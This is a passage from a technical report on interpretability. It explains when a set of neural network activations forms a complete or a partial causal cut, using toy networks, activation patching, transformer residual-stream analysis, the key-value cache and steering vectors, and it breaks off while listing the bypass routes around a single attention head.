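# Complete and partial causal cuts in neural network computation graphs

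## What it means for a set of activations to separate input from output

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Activations depend on the input, unlike the weights, which stay the same after training. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain why a network gives the outputs it does, usually pick out some of the activations and describe them. They may train a small classifier to detect a concept in the activations, break them into named features, or write a sentence about what they seem to encode.

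A set of activations forms a complete cut if all of the input's effect on the output passes through it, so the values of those activations determine the output. If some of the effect reaches the output by another path, the set forms a partial cut, and even a perfect description of its activations leaves that part of the effect unexplained. The difference is easy to overlook because most modern networks contain skip connections, which carry an activation past one or more layers and add or concatenate it to a later one.

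### The computation graph and the factorisation

A network's computation graph is a diagram of one forward pass, a single run from input to output. Each node is an activation, or a vector of activations treated as one node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the formula for the second uses the first directly. The arrows never form a loop. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat this graph as a causal graph, in which the nodes between input and output are "mediators". Researchers in medicine or economics mostly have to guess the causal graph, but researchers studying a neural network know it and can overwrite any node, then run the rest of the network.

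A set of nodes S is a complete cut if every directed path from the input to the output meets S. The function f that the network computes then splits in two:

f(x) = f₂(f₁(x))

When every path from the input to the output passes through a set of nodes S, the output can be written as f₂(f₁(x)), where f₁ maps the input x to the values on S and f₂ maps those values to the output. We can construct f₂ by starting at the output and repeatedly replacing each node with its formula in terms of the nodes that feed it, stopping at nodes in S. Any branch that doesn't reach S must end at a constant, because a branch ending at the input would be a path that avoids S. The resulting formula therefore contains only constants and the values on S.

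A set S is a partial cut if some paths meet it and others avoid it. The paths that avoid it are bypass paths, and the split becomes

f(x) = g(s(x), b(x))

where s(x) stands for the values on S and b(x) for whatever travels on the bypass paths. The function g needs both arguments. One can always choose b(x) so that S and the bypass nodes together make up a complete cut, which is a useful way to find out what a partial cut is missing.

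This vocabulary is not standard. Graph theorists use "separator", Mueller and colleagues use "causal bottleneck", and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use "cut-off" in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. The nearest published match is *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), which defines "complete" and "partial" cuts for language models, but more narrowly than this report does. Its complete cut is either all token positions of one layer or the last state before the output, and its partial cut is a part of such a layer that does not determine the output by itself. The phrase "complete causal cut" has no known originator. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses "cut" in a different sense, to mean removing a direction from an activation.

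### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one number as input and one as output:

m = ReLU(x − 1)

r = x + m

y = 2r

ReLU returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise. The arrow from x directly to r is a skip connection. Both paths from x to y pass through r, but only one passes through m, so r is a complete cut and m is a partial cut that the path through x → r bypasses.

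Patching means replacing an activation in one run by its value from another run and observing the output. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) writes this as M(x | A ← A(x′)): run the model M on x, but give node A the value it has on x′. With x = 3 as the run to patch and x = 1 as the source, the little network gives:

| Run | m | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x = 3, r patched from x = 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
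| x = 3, m patched from x = 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Patching r with its value from the run on x′ gives exactly that run's output, whatever the weights are, because f₂ receives f₁(x′) and so returns f(x′). Patching m replaces only part of the input to r, because r still receives the old x along the skip connection.

The values on a complete cut determine the output, so two inputs that produce the same values there must have equal outputs. A partial cut doesn't guarantee this. The inputs x = 0 and x = 1 both give m = 0, but their outputs are 0 and 2, so no analysis of m alone can distinguish the two runs.

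A complete cut S also keeps all the information about the input x that the output y carries, since y is a function of the values on S. S may also hold a lot of information about x that can't be recovered from y, because f₂ does not use it. The information f₂ does use may be in a form that no simple classifier can read.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied to the language model GPT-2, has names for these quantities. The total effect is the change in the output when the whole input changes. The indirect effect through a mediator is the change when only the mediator takes its new value, and the direct effect is the change when the input takes its new value but the mediator keeps the old one. In the toy network, the total effect of changing x from 3 to 1 is −8. The indirect effect through m is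 −4. The direct effect is also −4, since setting x = 1 while holding m at 2 gives r = 3 and y = 6. For r, the indirect effect is the whole −8 and the direct effect is zero, because r is a complete cut and the input can affect the output only through it.

Here, m accounts for half of the total effect, −4 out of −8, because the two routes meet in a sum and y is a multiple of that sum. If y = r² instead of 2r, the outputs of the two runs become 25 and 1, giving a total effect of −24, but the direct and indirect effects are −16 each and no longer add up to the total. The GPT-2 work examined this question for attention heads, the components that move information between words, by comparing the effect of intervening on all heads at once with the sum of the effects of separate interventions.

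Patching part of a complete cut can even have a larger effect than patching all of it. If r were m − x instead of x + m, the runs on 3 and on 1 would both give y = −2, a total effect of zero, yet patching m alone would move the output to −6. The direct effect through x cancels the indirect one in the unpatched network, and the patch removes only one of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz study this in language models. In a movie-review task with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the paired sentences differ in an adjective and a verb, copying the entire output of the third layer from one sentence to the other moves the answer by exactly the total effect, while copying the position of either word alone moves it about half as far. But patching a single direction in the last state, which an optimiser had selected for its strong effect on the answer, moved the answer three times as far as the total effect.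 By their account, a part has a larger effect than the whole, to a first approximation, exactly when the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. So the size of a patching effect at a partial cut does not measure a share of the total effect unless someone has also measured what the bypass does.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) applies the same distinction to routes in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A contribution from an early layer can reach the output along the skip connections, which bypass the later layers, or through the computations of later attention and MLP layers (an MLP layer is a small feedforward network applied at each position). The late layers therefore do not mediate every earlier contribution, even though they are computed afterwards. The paper uses an intervention to isolate the effect that passes through the late layers, and finds that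 late MLPs carry about three times as much of it as late attention.

### Guaranteed results and measured ones

When patching fully reproduces the other run's output, the result is informative only if it could have come out differently. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) patches the full state after each layer of TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, recovers about 100% of the effect at every layer, and calls this consistent with a highly distributed representation. The result is equally consistent with a highly localized one, because patching the full state after a layer recovers the full effect in any such network, even one in which a single neuron produces it. The test can reveal a bug in the patching code, but not how distributed the representation is.

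*Refit the Probe* tests both complete and partial cuts in a sequence model with state-space and convolutional layers, patching only the position from which the model's answer comes. After the last layer, the patch is a complete cut, and recovery is "trivially 1.000" because no other position can influence the answer. One layer earlier, the patch is a partial cut because the remaining block still combines the patched position with the unpatched ones. Recovery there is 97.5% on a parity task and 98.4% on a bracket-matching task. These two figures are empirical findings that, on these tasks, very little information bypasses the patch through the other positions at that depth.

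A cut can be partial in the computation graph but nearly complete in practice. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) gives an example from a small transformer trained on modular addition. Removing the skip connection around the MLP layer left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, a large relative increase but a tiny absolute one. Removing the skip connection around the attention heads in the same network raised the loss to 19.1, well worse than chance. Because the graph has a bypass in both places, it took an experiment to show that the one around the MLP layer hardly affects performance, and that result is for one trained network on one task.

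### What has to be in the cut

In a network without skip connections, the output of any layer is a complete cut, because it is the only input to the next layer. With skip connections, whether a set of activations is a complete cut depends on exactly where they are measured. Li and colleagues, who base their definition of a world model on a factorisation X → Z → Y, require Z to come after the addition that combines the layer's own contribution with the skipped activation. In the toy network, r meets this requirement but m does not, though the two may be only one line apart in the program.

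For a transformer, Z is the set of vectors for all tokens at one layer. After the last layer, the last token's vector is enough, since only that vector is used to predict the next token. Li and colleagues discuss the effect of using an incomplete set in Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Its internal vectors encode the state of the board, and earlier experimenters had edited that state in the last token's vector to change the predicted move. Editing at a single layer worked, but less reliably than repeating the edit over several layers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the vectors of earlier tokens, which still encoded the unedited board and passed that information to later layers.

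Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Training Under Challenge*, arrive at cuts from another side. They want to know whether a training run has got stuck, and to find out they rebuild segments of the network and check whether the complete model improves. For that they need to store a network's state partway through and resume from it exactly. Each cut must hold every "live" tensor, meaning every array of values that some later step will still use, along with any other state the continuation requires. They list natural cuts for eight families of architecture:

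| Architecture | Where to cut | What the cut has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | boundary of a hidden block | activations, normalisation state |
| CNN or ResNet (image networks) | boundary of a stage or residual group | feature map, skip stream, buffers |
| Transformer | residual stream (the running sum at each token) after a block | token states, masks, positions, cache policy |
| Graph network | a round of message passing | node, edge and global states |
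| Recurrent or state-space model | a recurrent stage or time window | hidden, recurrent and auxiliary state |
| U-Net (image-to-image network) | a stage of the encoder or decoder | the stage's activation and all live skip tensors |
| Mixture of experts | a router with its group of experts | routing state, expert outputs, capacity state |
| Deep unfolding (layers that mimic an iterative algorithm) | one iteration | current iterate, auxiliary variables |

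The right-hand column lists more items than most interpretability papers would include. Descriptions of "the activations at layer 12" seldom mention masks, positions and caches, but these are needed to continue the computation exactly.

A network often has inputs besides the one under study, and these affect whether a cut is complete. An image generator, for example, may take a text prompt, random noise and a timestep, a number that indicates how far denoising has progressed. Suppose the toy network had a timestep t that enters at the end, y = 2r + t. Then r = 5 gives 10 when t = 0 and 11 when t = 1, so r is no longer a complete cut. Yeganegi and colleagues solve this by including the extra state in the cut. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave such side inputs out of the cut but require them to be equal in the two runs being compared, so that they behave like constants. The second solution is convenient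 and usually harmless, but the cut is then complete only for runs with the same side inputs, so someone who later compares runs with different timesteps cannot rely on it.

Completeness depends, too, on what the researcher chose to draw. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe that choice as a step in the research: the nodes may be attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or a separate node for each token position. The arrows have to be faithful to the computation, but the computation does not fully determine them, and they decide which effects count as direct. A running example in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) makes the point with a two-layer network that has skip connections:

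A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

Two different graphs can correctly represent the same function. In one, A = f₀(x) + x is a node, and it is a complete cut. In the other, f₀(x) + x replaces A wherever it occurs, so x and f₀ both have arrows to f₁ and to the output, and f₀ by itself is only a partial cut.

Much of the work on circuits, the small subgraphs that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour, uses the expanded kind of drawing. Its nodes are usually heads and MLP layers, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, with an arrow wherever one's output can contribute to another, even many layers later. The running sum that joins them is not a node, though the program computes it at every step. A reader looking for a complete cut in such a graph may therefore find only large sets of components and conclude that the network has no small cut, when the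 diagram may simply have left it out.

### Trivial cuts, summaries and what they describe

The input and the output are both complete cuts, since every path starts at the input and ends at the output. Patching the whole input reproduces the other run perfectly but explains nothing, which is a good reason not to treat completeness as an achievement. Mueller and colleagues similarly complain that full layers contain so much information that knowing something is "in" a layer explains little.

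To exclude trivial cases, Li and colleagues call a model of the world inside a network *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute it from the input, and *emergent* only if none could compute it from the output. The input condition can exclude even representations of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, because statistics on which words occur together already contain a rough linear version of them. If a network receives such statistics as input, finding the same representation in its middle layers does not show that earlier layers computed it.

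A cut becomes useful when a summary, meaning a simpler description, can stand in for its activations. The summary might be a sparse code, a sentence, or the output of a probe (a small classifier trained on activations). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations in general as simplified surrogate models, to be judged by how well they answer a declared set of questions about the network. On that view, a summary can be called correct only with respect to specified questions.

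A summary of a complete cut can still be incomplete. Li and colleagues call a summary "causally complete" if it determines the output by itself. In the toy network, "r is greater than 3" is a true summary of a complete cut, but it determines only whether y is greater than 6, not the value of y. Their real example is a neuron in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Fixing that neuron at zero produced negative continuations, and fixing it at one produced positive ones. The neuron controls the tone but generally does not determine the next character. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a causally complete model of the world inside ChatGPT, though they think it possible for networks trained on synthetic tasks.

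One way to test a summary is to reconstruct the activations from it, splice the reconstruction in place of the original, and run the rest of the network. At a complete cut, everything downstream is computed from the reconstruction, so no other path can hide a reconstruction error that matters to the output. At a partial cut, the bypass still carries its original values. For example, replacing m in the toy network with the constant 0, which contains no information about the input, leaves the output exactly right for every x up to 1, and at x = 3 gives 6 instead of 10. A high score after splicing at a partial cut may therefore be mostly due to the bypass, and an experimenter needs a baseline, such as this same constant, to check whether it is.

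A probe's result needs a different check because probes detect what is encoded rather than what is used, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts it. In the paper, a probe trained on a language model with random weights still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy. Measuring at a complete cut does not solve this problem, because the activations there contain everything the output uses but may also contain information it does not use.

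Even a flawless summary of a complete cut describes only a state and leaves out the computations before and after it. The value r = 5 could come from a network that adds 3 and 2, or from one that computes 2x − 1 without a ReLU. Nor can one tell from the value that the next step is to double it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* shows why this matters, using a network with three hidden neurons that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get S1, keeps the third in a separate state w, and then adds S1 and w. A complete cut needs both S1 and w, because the third number bypasses S1. A network that added the last two numbers first would give the same sum on every ordinary run, so telling the two apart requires patching. If S1 from a run on 4, 5 and 6 is put into a run on 1, 2 and 3, the hypothesis predicts an output of 12 (4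 + 5 + 3).

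## The residual stream of a transformer after one block

A transformer language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Each vector starts as the token's embedding. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself and the layers communicate only through it.

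Li and colleagues use the residual stream at a single depth, meaning the vectors of all tokens at one layer, as their complete cut for transformers. Most experiments, though, record or replace the vector at just one position.

### The update equations

Write h(ℓ, i) for the residual vector at position i after block ℓ, and h(0, i) for the embedding. A block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. In the "pre-norm" design of most current models, it computes

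mid(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + Attn(N(h(ℓ−1, 1)), …, N(h(ℓ−1, i)))

h(ℓ, i) = mid(ℓ, i) + MLP(N(mid(ℓ, i)))

The function N normalises a vector by rescaling it to a standard size (some models first subtract the mean of its entries). "Pre-norm" means that the model applies N to the input of each layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the equations in nearly this form and add that early transformers normalised the output of each layer instead.

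Attention is the only part of the block that combines information from different positions. An attention layer has several heads, and each head multiplies the normalised vector at every position by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. A mask blocks the positions after i, so the head compares the query at position i only with the keys of positions 1 to i. It turns the results into weights that add up to one, takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at i. The MLP works on each position separately. After the last block, L, the model normalises the vector at the last position, n, and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, one score for each possible next token.

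Every path from the tokens to the prediction passes through the set of vectors h(ℓ, 1) to h(ℓ, n), which are all at the same depth. Block ℓ+1 computes its queries, keys and values from normalised versions of these vectors, and its first skip connection carries the vectors themselves. Both terms of mid(ℓ+1, i) therefore come from the set, and so does h(ℓ+1, i), because the MLP and the second skip connection start from mid(ℓ+1, i). The same reasoning applies to every later block, up to the logits.

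Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the result by this induction over layers in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They call it the residual Markov property, meaning that the distribution over next tokens depends on the state at layer ℓ but not on how that state arose. Later blocks also use the position numbers and the mask, but these are the same for any two texts of equal length, so they are side inputs in the sense of the previous section.

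The proof also holds for the original "post-norm" arrangement, which normalises after each addition. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), the pre-norm variant replaced post-norm because pre-norm is easier to train. In a post-norm block, the next layer and the next skip connection both take the normalised sum as input, so the normalised sums at all positions form a complete cut. The proof fails only for designs in which a block also takes input directly from the outputs of several earlier blocks.

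In a pre-norm model, the normalised vectors N(h(ℓ, i)) are only a partial cut, even at all positions. RMSNorm, the usual choice of N in recent models, gives the same result for a vector and for twice that vector, as Qasim and colleagues point out, but the skip connection carries the vector at its original length. This is easy to miss when recording activations, because the normalised vectors seem to hold the same information as h(ℓ, i), and many programs make them easy to save as "the input to the attention layer". Only the final normalisation, just before the logits, has no skip connection around it.

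### Between attention and MLP

In a block that runs attention first and the MLP second, the vectors mid(ℓ, i) at all positions also form a complete cut, because everything later in the block, including the second skip connection, starts from them. Researchers use these points in the residual stream interchangeably. For example, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the stream before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP.

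Some models run the two layers side by side. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the formula for such a parallel block:

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

Here FF is the MLP, and LN₁ and LN₂ are two normalisations. The MLP now receives x without the attention layer's contribution. The sum x + Attn(LN₁(x)) is still easy to compute, but it is now only a partial cut, because the path from x through the MLP bypasses it.

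An example with a scalar residual stream shows the difference between sequential and parallel blocks. Suppose the MLP adds ReLU(z − 1) for an input z, and there is no normalisation. In the first run the block's input x is 3 and attention adds 0, and in the second x is 1 and attention adds 2, so the sum after attention is 3 in both. In a sequential block the MLP receives this sum, so both runs end at 5. In a parallel block the MLP receives x, so the first run ends at 5 and the second at 3. Adding the MLP's output to the set would make the parallel block's cut complete again, though it is simpler to cut at the end of the block.

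Parallel blocks are still in use. *Command A* (2025) describes a language model for businesses that uses them because they performed as well as ordinary blocks and ran significantly faster. The Pythia models, on which researchers have done many patching experiments, also use parallel blocks. Code that patches the middle of a block will often run on such models without an error message, so it helps to check the architecture first.

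### One position is usually a partial cut

Take three tokens and two blocks, and let each residual vector be a single number. Leave out the MLPs, since they move nothing between positions, and let attention add to each position the sum of all earlier positions. A real head would compute its weights from queries and keys, but here they are all 1. The output y is the number at position 3 after block 2. Run A starts from the embeddings 1, 2, 3 and run B from 4, 0, 1:

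| Depth | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| embeddings | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 0, 1 |
| after block 1 | 1, 3, 6 | 4, 4, 5 |
| after block 2 | 1, 4, 10 | 4, 8, 13 |

Patching values from run B into run A gives:

| Depth of the patch | Positions from run B | y |
|---|---|---|
| after block 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 13 |
| after block 1 | 3 | 9 |
| after block 1 | 1 and 2 | 14 |
| after block 2 | 3 | 13 |
| after block 2 | 1 and 2 | 10 |

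After block 1, only patching all three positions reproduces run B. Patching position 3 alone gives 5 + 1 + 3 = 9, because the attention layer in block 2 still adds run A's values from positions 1 and 2. The output falls from run A's 10, although run B's output is higher than 10. The value at position 3 also does not determine the output by itself. The embeddings 2, 1, 3 give 2, 3, 6 after block 1, with the same 6 at position 3 as in run A, but the output is 11.

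After block 2 no attention layer remains, so the vector at position 3 alone determines y. In a full transformer, the vector at position n is already sufficient at mid(L, n), before the last MLP, because that MLP uses only the vector at its own position. This is true only when the output is the prediction of the token after position n. During training, a model predicts the next token at every position, and if the output includes all of these predictions, the cut must include every position even after the last block.

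The causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions, also makes the last position special in practice. Information from earlier tokens can affect the next-token prediction only if attention moves it to the last position, so patching experiments can measure when it arrives.

### Patching by layer and position

Replacing the whole residual stream after one block with the stream from another run must reproduce the other run's predictions. Qasim and colleagues ran SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 30 layers, on "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual vectors with those from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched run's predictions and the Australian run's, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was exactly zero at every layer.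 They got the same result at all 24 layers of a second small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The paper presents this as confirmation that the stream is a complete state but, as with TabPFN, no other result was possible.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice, because patching all positions would be uninformative. Patching all positions is also difficult because two prompts often differ in length, so their positions do not match one to one. The study pairs positions by interpolating between fixed markers in its prompt template.

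Patching one position can give informative results because the rest of the run stays as it was. *Look Before You Leap* did this in 2023 with retrieval tasks. Each prompt has a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as which city the story takes place in. The experimenters copied the residual vector at the last position from one prompt into the run on another, for one layer at a time, and averaged over 100 such pairs per task. In Pythia-2.8b, on question answering, there were three outcomes:

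- Before layer 13, the patch changed nothing, and the model answered the second prompt's question about the second prompt's story.
- At layers 15 and 16, it answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts.
- After layer 27, it gave the first prompt's answer, with more than 80% of the usual probability.

The middle outcome could not occur at a complete cut. By layer 16 the last position holds the request, but the story is still at the earlier positions, and later attention layers retrieve the answer from there. Across 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and 15 tasks, the experimenters tested the 106 combinations in which the model could do the task reliably. In 98 of them, the mixed answer reached at least 70% of the normal probability of a correct one.

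They also used the bypass to correct wrong answers. They inserted a distractor into each story to make the model name a different city. For Pythia-12b, the distractor that worked was a Russian sentence repeated seven times, which reduced accuracy to 15.5%. They then copied in the last position's vector from a single trusted prompt that asked the same question, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. This patch replaced the request but left the story unchanged, whereas a patch at a complete cut would have made the model return the trusted prompt's city every time.

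Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) extended the method to images in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both pictures and text. They gave it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. They designed each pair of runs so that every kind of information a patch could carry would lead to a different letter. A patch at the colon just before the answer had almost no effect up to layer 20, and the model kept its original answer in at least 99.6% of cases. A patch at any layer from 23 to 29 made the model give the letter in its own picture at the location of the other run's answer. From layer 30 on, the model gave the other run's letter in at least 95% of cases. The vector at the colon therefore contains the answer's location before it contains the letter itself.

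When they repeated the patch at every text token, they found the location at only two of them, weakly at the word for the shape in layers 16 to 20, and then at the colon from layer 23. They traced the route between the two to 16 attention heads, most of them in layers 19 to 23. When they blocked those heads from attending to the text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers. A patch at the colon before layer 19 is therefore ineffective because the location bypasses it through these heads.

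How much a single position leaves out is easiest to see when an experiment also patches the rest. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, did so with three-digit additions in Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary has a single token for each possible sum. At each depth Yan replaced either the last position or all the others, two sets that together make up the complete cut, and counted how often the model gave the other prompt's sum:

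| Depth of the patch | Last position only | All other positions |
|---|---|---|
| up to block 16 | 0% | about 99% |
| blocks 17 to 32 | 100% | about 0% |

All the prompts end in the same characters, so the last position starts without any information about the numbers, and the other positions hold everything that matters. After block 17, the last position holds everything that matters, and the other positions are no longer needed. A second test confirms this boundary. Setting the attention layers' output to zero in blocks 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or more, but doing the same in block 17 as well reduced it to about zero. The fifteen attention layers after block 17 could all carry information from the other positions around this cut, but on this task they don't. For this model, task and prompt format, the last position's vector after block 17 is therefore a complete cut in practice, although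 the graph guarantees one only after the attention layer in block 32.

In other tasks, information reaches the last position in stages. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a Llama model adds a number of days to a weekday. Residual patching on 4,096 pairs of prompts showed that the number reached the last position at layer 15 and the weekday at about layer 18, after which the answer was there too. Because the number arrives first, the last position never holds the weekday without the number at any layer, so a patch there cannot test the weekday by itself.

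### Generation, the cache and recurrent networks

A language model generates text by predicting one token, appending it to the text and running again. To avoid recomputing the whole text each time, programs store the keys and values of past tokens at every layer in a key-value cache. At each step they process only the newest token, and the attention heads compare its queries with the stored keys.

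When a transformer generates a token using cached keys and values, the newest token's residual vector after block ℓ is only a partial cut. The cached keys and values of blocks ℓ+1 to L also carry information from the earlier text to the prediction, without passing through that vector. A complete cut must include both. An experimenter who edits only the newest token's vector during generation therefore leaves the cache unchanged, and later blocks still read from it.

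A cut between one step and the next must include more. The next token starts at the bottom of the network, and each block uses its own layer's cache, so the cut must include the cache of every layer. The only other link between the steps is the token just generated, which counts as the next input. The old residual vectors are not in this cut, because nothing uses them once their keys and values are in the cache.

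Qasim and colleagues recomputed the keys and values at each layer from the residual vectors entering that layer, in six models, and the results matched the cache exactly in all layers with ordinary attention. The cache is redundant in this sense, as they argue. A single stored vector per token can also serve all layers, as they claim, but generally only if it is stored before block 1. Those vectors are the embeddings, which hold the same information as the text. Vectors stored after block 10 are enough to recompute the caches of later blocks, provided that the program runs those blocks again for every past token, but they are generally not enough to recompute the caches of blocks 1 to 10, which the next token also needs.

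For Gemma 3-4B, which has 34 layers, the paper compares 136 KB per token for the key-value cache with 5 KB for one residual vector. Storing a residual vector for every layer would take 34 × 5 = 170 KB per token, more than the cache. The cache is smaller because each layer's keys and values together have 2,048 numbers per token, while a residual vector has 2,560.

Gemma also shows the effect of missing side inputs. In 29 of its 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. The recomputed values were still exact in those layers, but the keys were wrong because, according to the paper, these layers number positions from the start of the window. When the program recomputed everything without a cache and ignored the window, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, close to chance. The residual vectors had lost no information, but continuing the computation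 from them also required the right positions and mask.

A recurrent network needs no growing cache. It computes a hidden state s(t) from the previous state and the new input:

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

Earlier inputs can affect later outputs only through s(t), so the state is a complete cut between time steps, given the later inputs. Li and colleagues accordingly treat the recursively built state as the natural place to look for a world model in such networks. If the network has several recurrent layers, the cut has to include the state of each. The cut stays the same size however long the text becomes, while a transformer's cache usually grows with every token.

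Gandikota and colleagues explain that what a transformer computes at one token in layer ℓ can reach later tokens only in layer ℓ+1 or above. If the model passed a state from token to token, as a recurrent network does, it would run out of layers after a few dozen steps. To keep track of its progress, it has to recompute that progress at each token from the tokens it has already written.

When a question has several right answers, Qwen3-VL-8B lists letters separated by commas, and the residual vector at a comma records the place in the picture that the list has reached. Copying this vector into a run that had not yet written any letter made the model skip a panel, as if it had already listed it, in 91.0% of pairs at layer 20 and 70.0% at layer 21. One vector at one layer was enough to carry the progress, even though the model has to rebuild it for every new answer.

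### What a summary of the stream can support

A sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a vector as a few active features) can summarize the residual vectors at all positions after block ℓ. If a summary of these vectors loses nothing, it covers everything about the text that the later blocks can use. This is guaranteed only when the summary includes every position. If the last position contains no trace of a fact, that shows only that the fact has not reached that position yet, as at the colon in layers 1 to 20 of Qwen3-VL-8B.

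Because the residual stream is a sum, its value does not show which component wrote a feature. A feature found at one layer may have been written many layers earlier, since, as Elhage and colleagues note, information stays in the stream until a layer actively deletes it. They also expect the stream to be unusually hard to interpret because so many neurons write to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. They proposed following the separate contributions instead. Ferrando and colleagues show how to do this for the logits by splitting the last residual vector into the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. That analysis needs the individual outputs, each of which is only a partial cut.

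The residual stream after a block also doesn't show how or where the model computed a feature. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) copied the last position's vector from the greeting "Hello, how are you today?" into a run on "What is the weather in Tokyo?", one layer at a time. Some layer always has the largest effect, but the paper warns against concluding that the model decides there whether to call a weather service, because patching the whole vector also replaces whatever earlier layers have accumulated in it. The model could have made the decision many layers earlier.

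The computation after the cut can also vary while the patching result stays the same. *Look Before You Leap* found heads in Pythia-2.8b that helped retrieve the city's name only when it was one particular name, such as Cusco. At the level of whole layers, all cities showed the same clear division between request and retrieval, even though different heads did the retrieving.

The summary also doesn't show whether later layers use a feature, and Yan's additions suggest that a lot of information can go unused. After block 17, the vectors at the two numbers' positions presumably still hold a good deal of information about the numbers, and a probe would probably find it. Yet replacing all of these vectors changed almost none of the answers.

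### Why adding a vector has no predictable effect

Because layers write to the stream by addition, researchers often intervene by addition too. For instance, they may add a steering vector to the stream to push the model towards a topic or a tone. Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that such an addition is not guaranteed to carry through to the output in a simple way, although Elhage and colleagues' description of the stream as having a "deeply linear structure" can suggest that it is.

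A late residual vector is the sum of all earlier contributions at its position, but it is not a linear function of the residual vector after an earlier block q. Adding a vector v after block q changes the input to every later layer, and each layer's contribution then changes nonlinearly, so the late vector does not generally change by v or by a simple function of v. The MLPs and the normalisation cause most of this nonlinearity, and attention adds to it by drawing on other positions.

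A block can erase a change to its input even though it only adds an update to the residual stream. For example, suppose the stream is a single number h, and the block turns h into h − ReLU(h − 2). Adding 1 to h = 1 raises the result from 1 to 2, but adding 1 to h = 3 changes nothing, because the block turns both 3 and 4 into 2.

Hewitt also points out that a network without skip connections is linear in the same sense, because its latest vector is a weighted sum of all layer outputs so far, with a weight of one on the last and zero on the rest. Since every network has this property, it cannot be what makes steering work.

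Hewitt does not deny that steering often works. He suggests that skip connections may make it easier for training to find functions on which additions have regular effects, and asks researchers to judge each method by its results rather than by appeal to the architecture. The one exception is at the end, where the logits are a linear function of the last layer's vector. Elhage and colleagues mostly analysed transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and treated the normalisation as a change of scale, so much of what Hewitt objects to was absent from their models.

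To change the tens digit of a sum from 2 to 5 in Llama-3-8B, Yan subtracted a vector that represents a tens digit of 2 from the last position and added one that represents a 5, which should turn 423 into 453. This worked well with vectors learned from sums that had the same hundreds digit. Vectors learned from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly failed until Yan rotated them with a map fitted to the new case. Yan made all of these edits after block 17, where the last position is a complete cut in practice, so information left at other positions cannot explain the failures. The effect of an added vector depends on what else the position holds, even at a complete cut.

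## The output of a single attention head

The residual stream after a block contains everything that the later blocks use, but it doesn't show which component wrote what, so researchers study individual components, most often attention heads. One head's output can be simple enough to describe in a sentence, such as "it copies the name Mary to the last position". But a single head's output is only a partial cut, and removing the head often changes the model's answer much less than such a description would suggest.

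### What a head adds and what goes around it

In block ℓ, head j adds this vector to the residual stream at position i:

head(ℓ, j, i) = W_O · Σₖ a(i, k) · W_V · N(h(ℓ−1, k))

The sum runs over positions k from 1 to i. The attention weights a(i, k) determine where the head takes information from. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what it takes and what it writes. The stream then becomes

mid(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + head(ℓ, 1, i) + … + head(ℓ, H, i)

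where H is the number of heads in the layer. Even if we take one head's output at every position, information can bypass it in four ways:

- The skip connection carries h(ℓ−1, i) past the whole attention layer.
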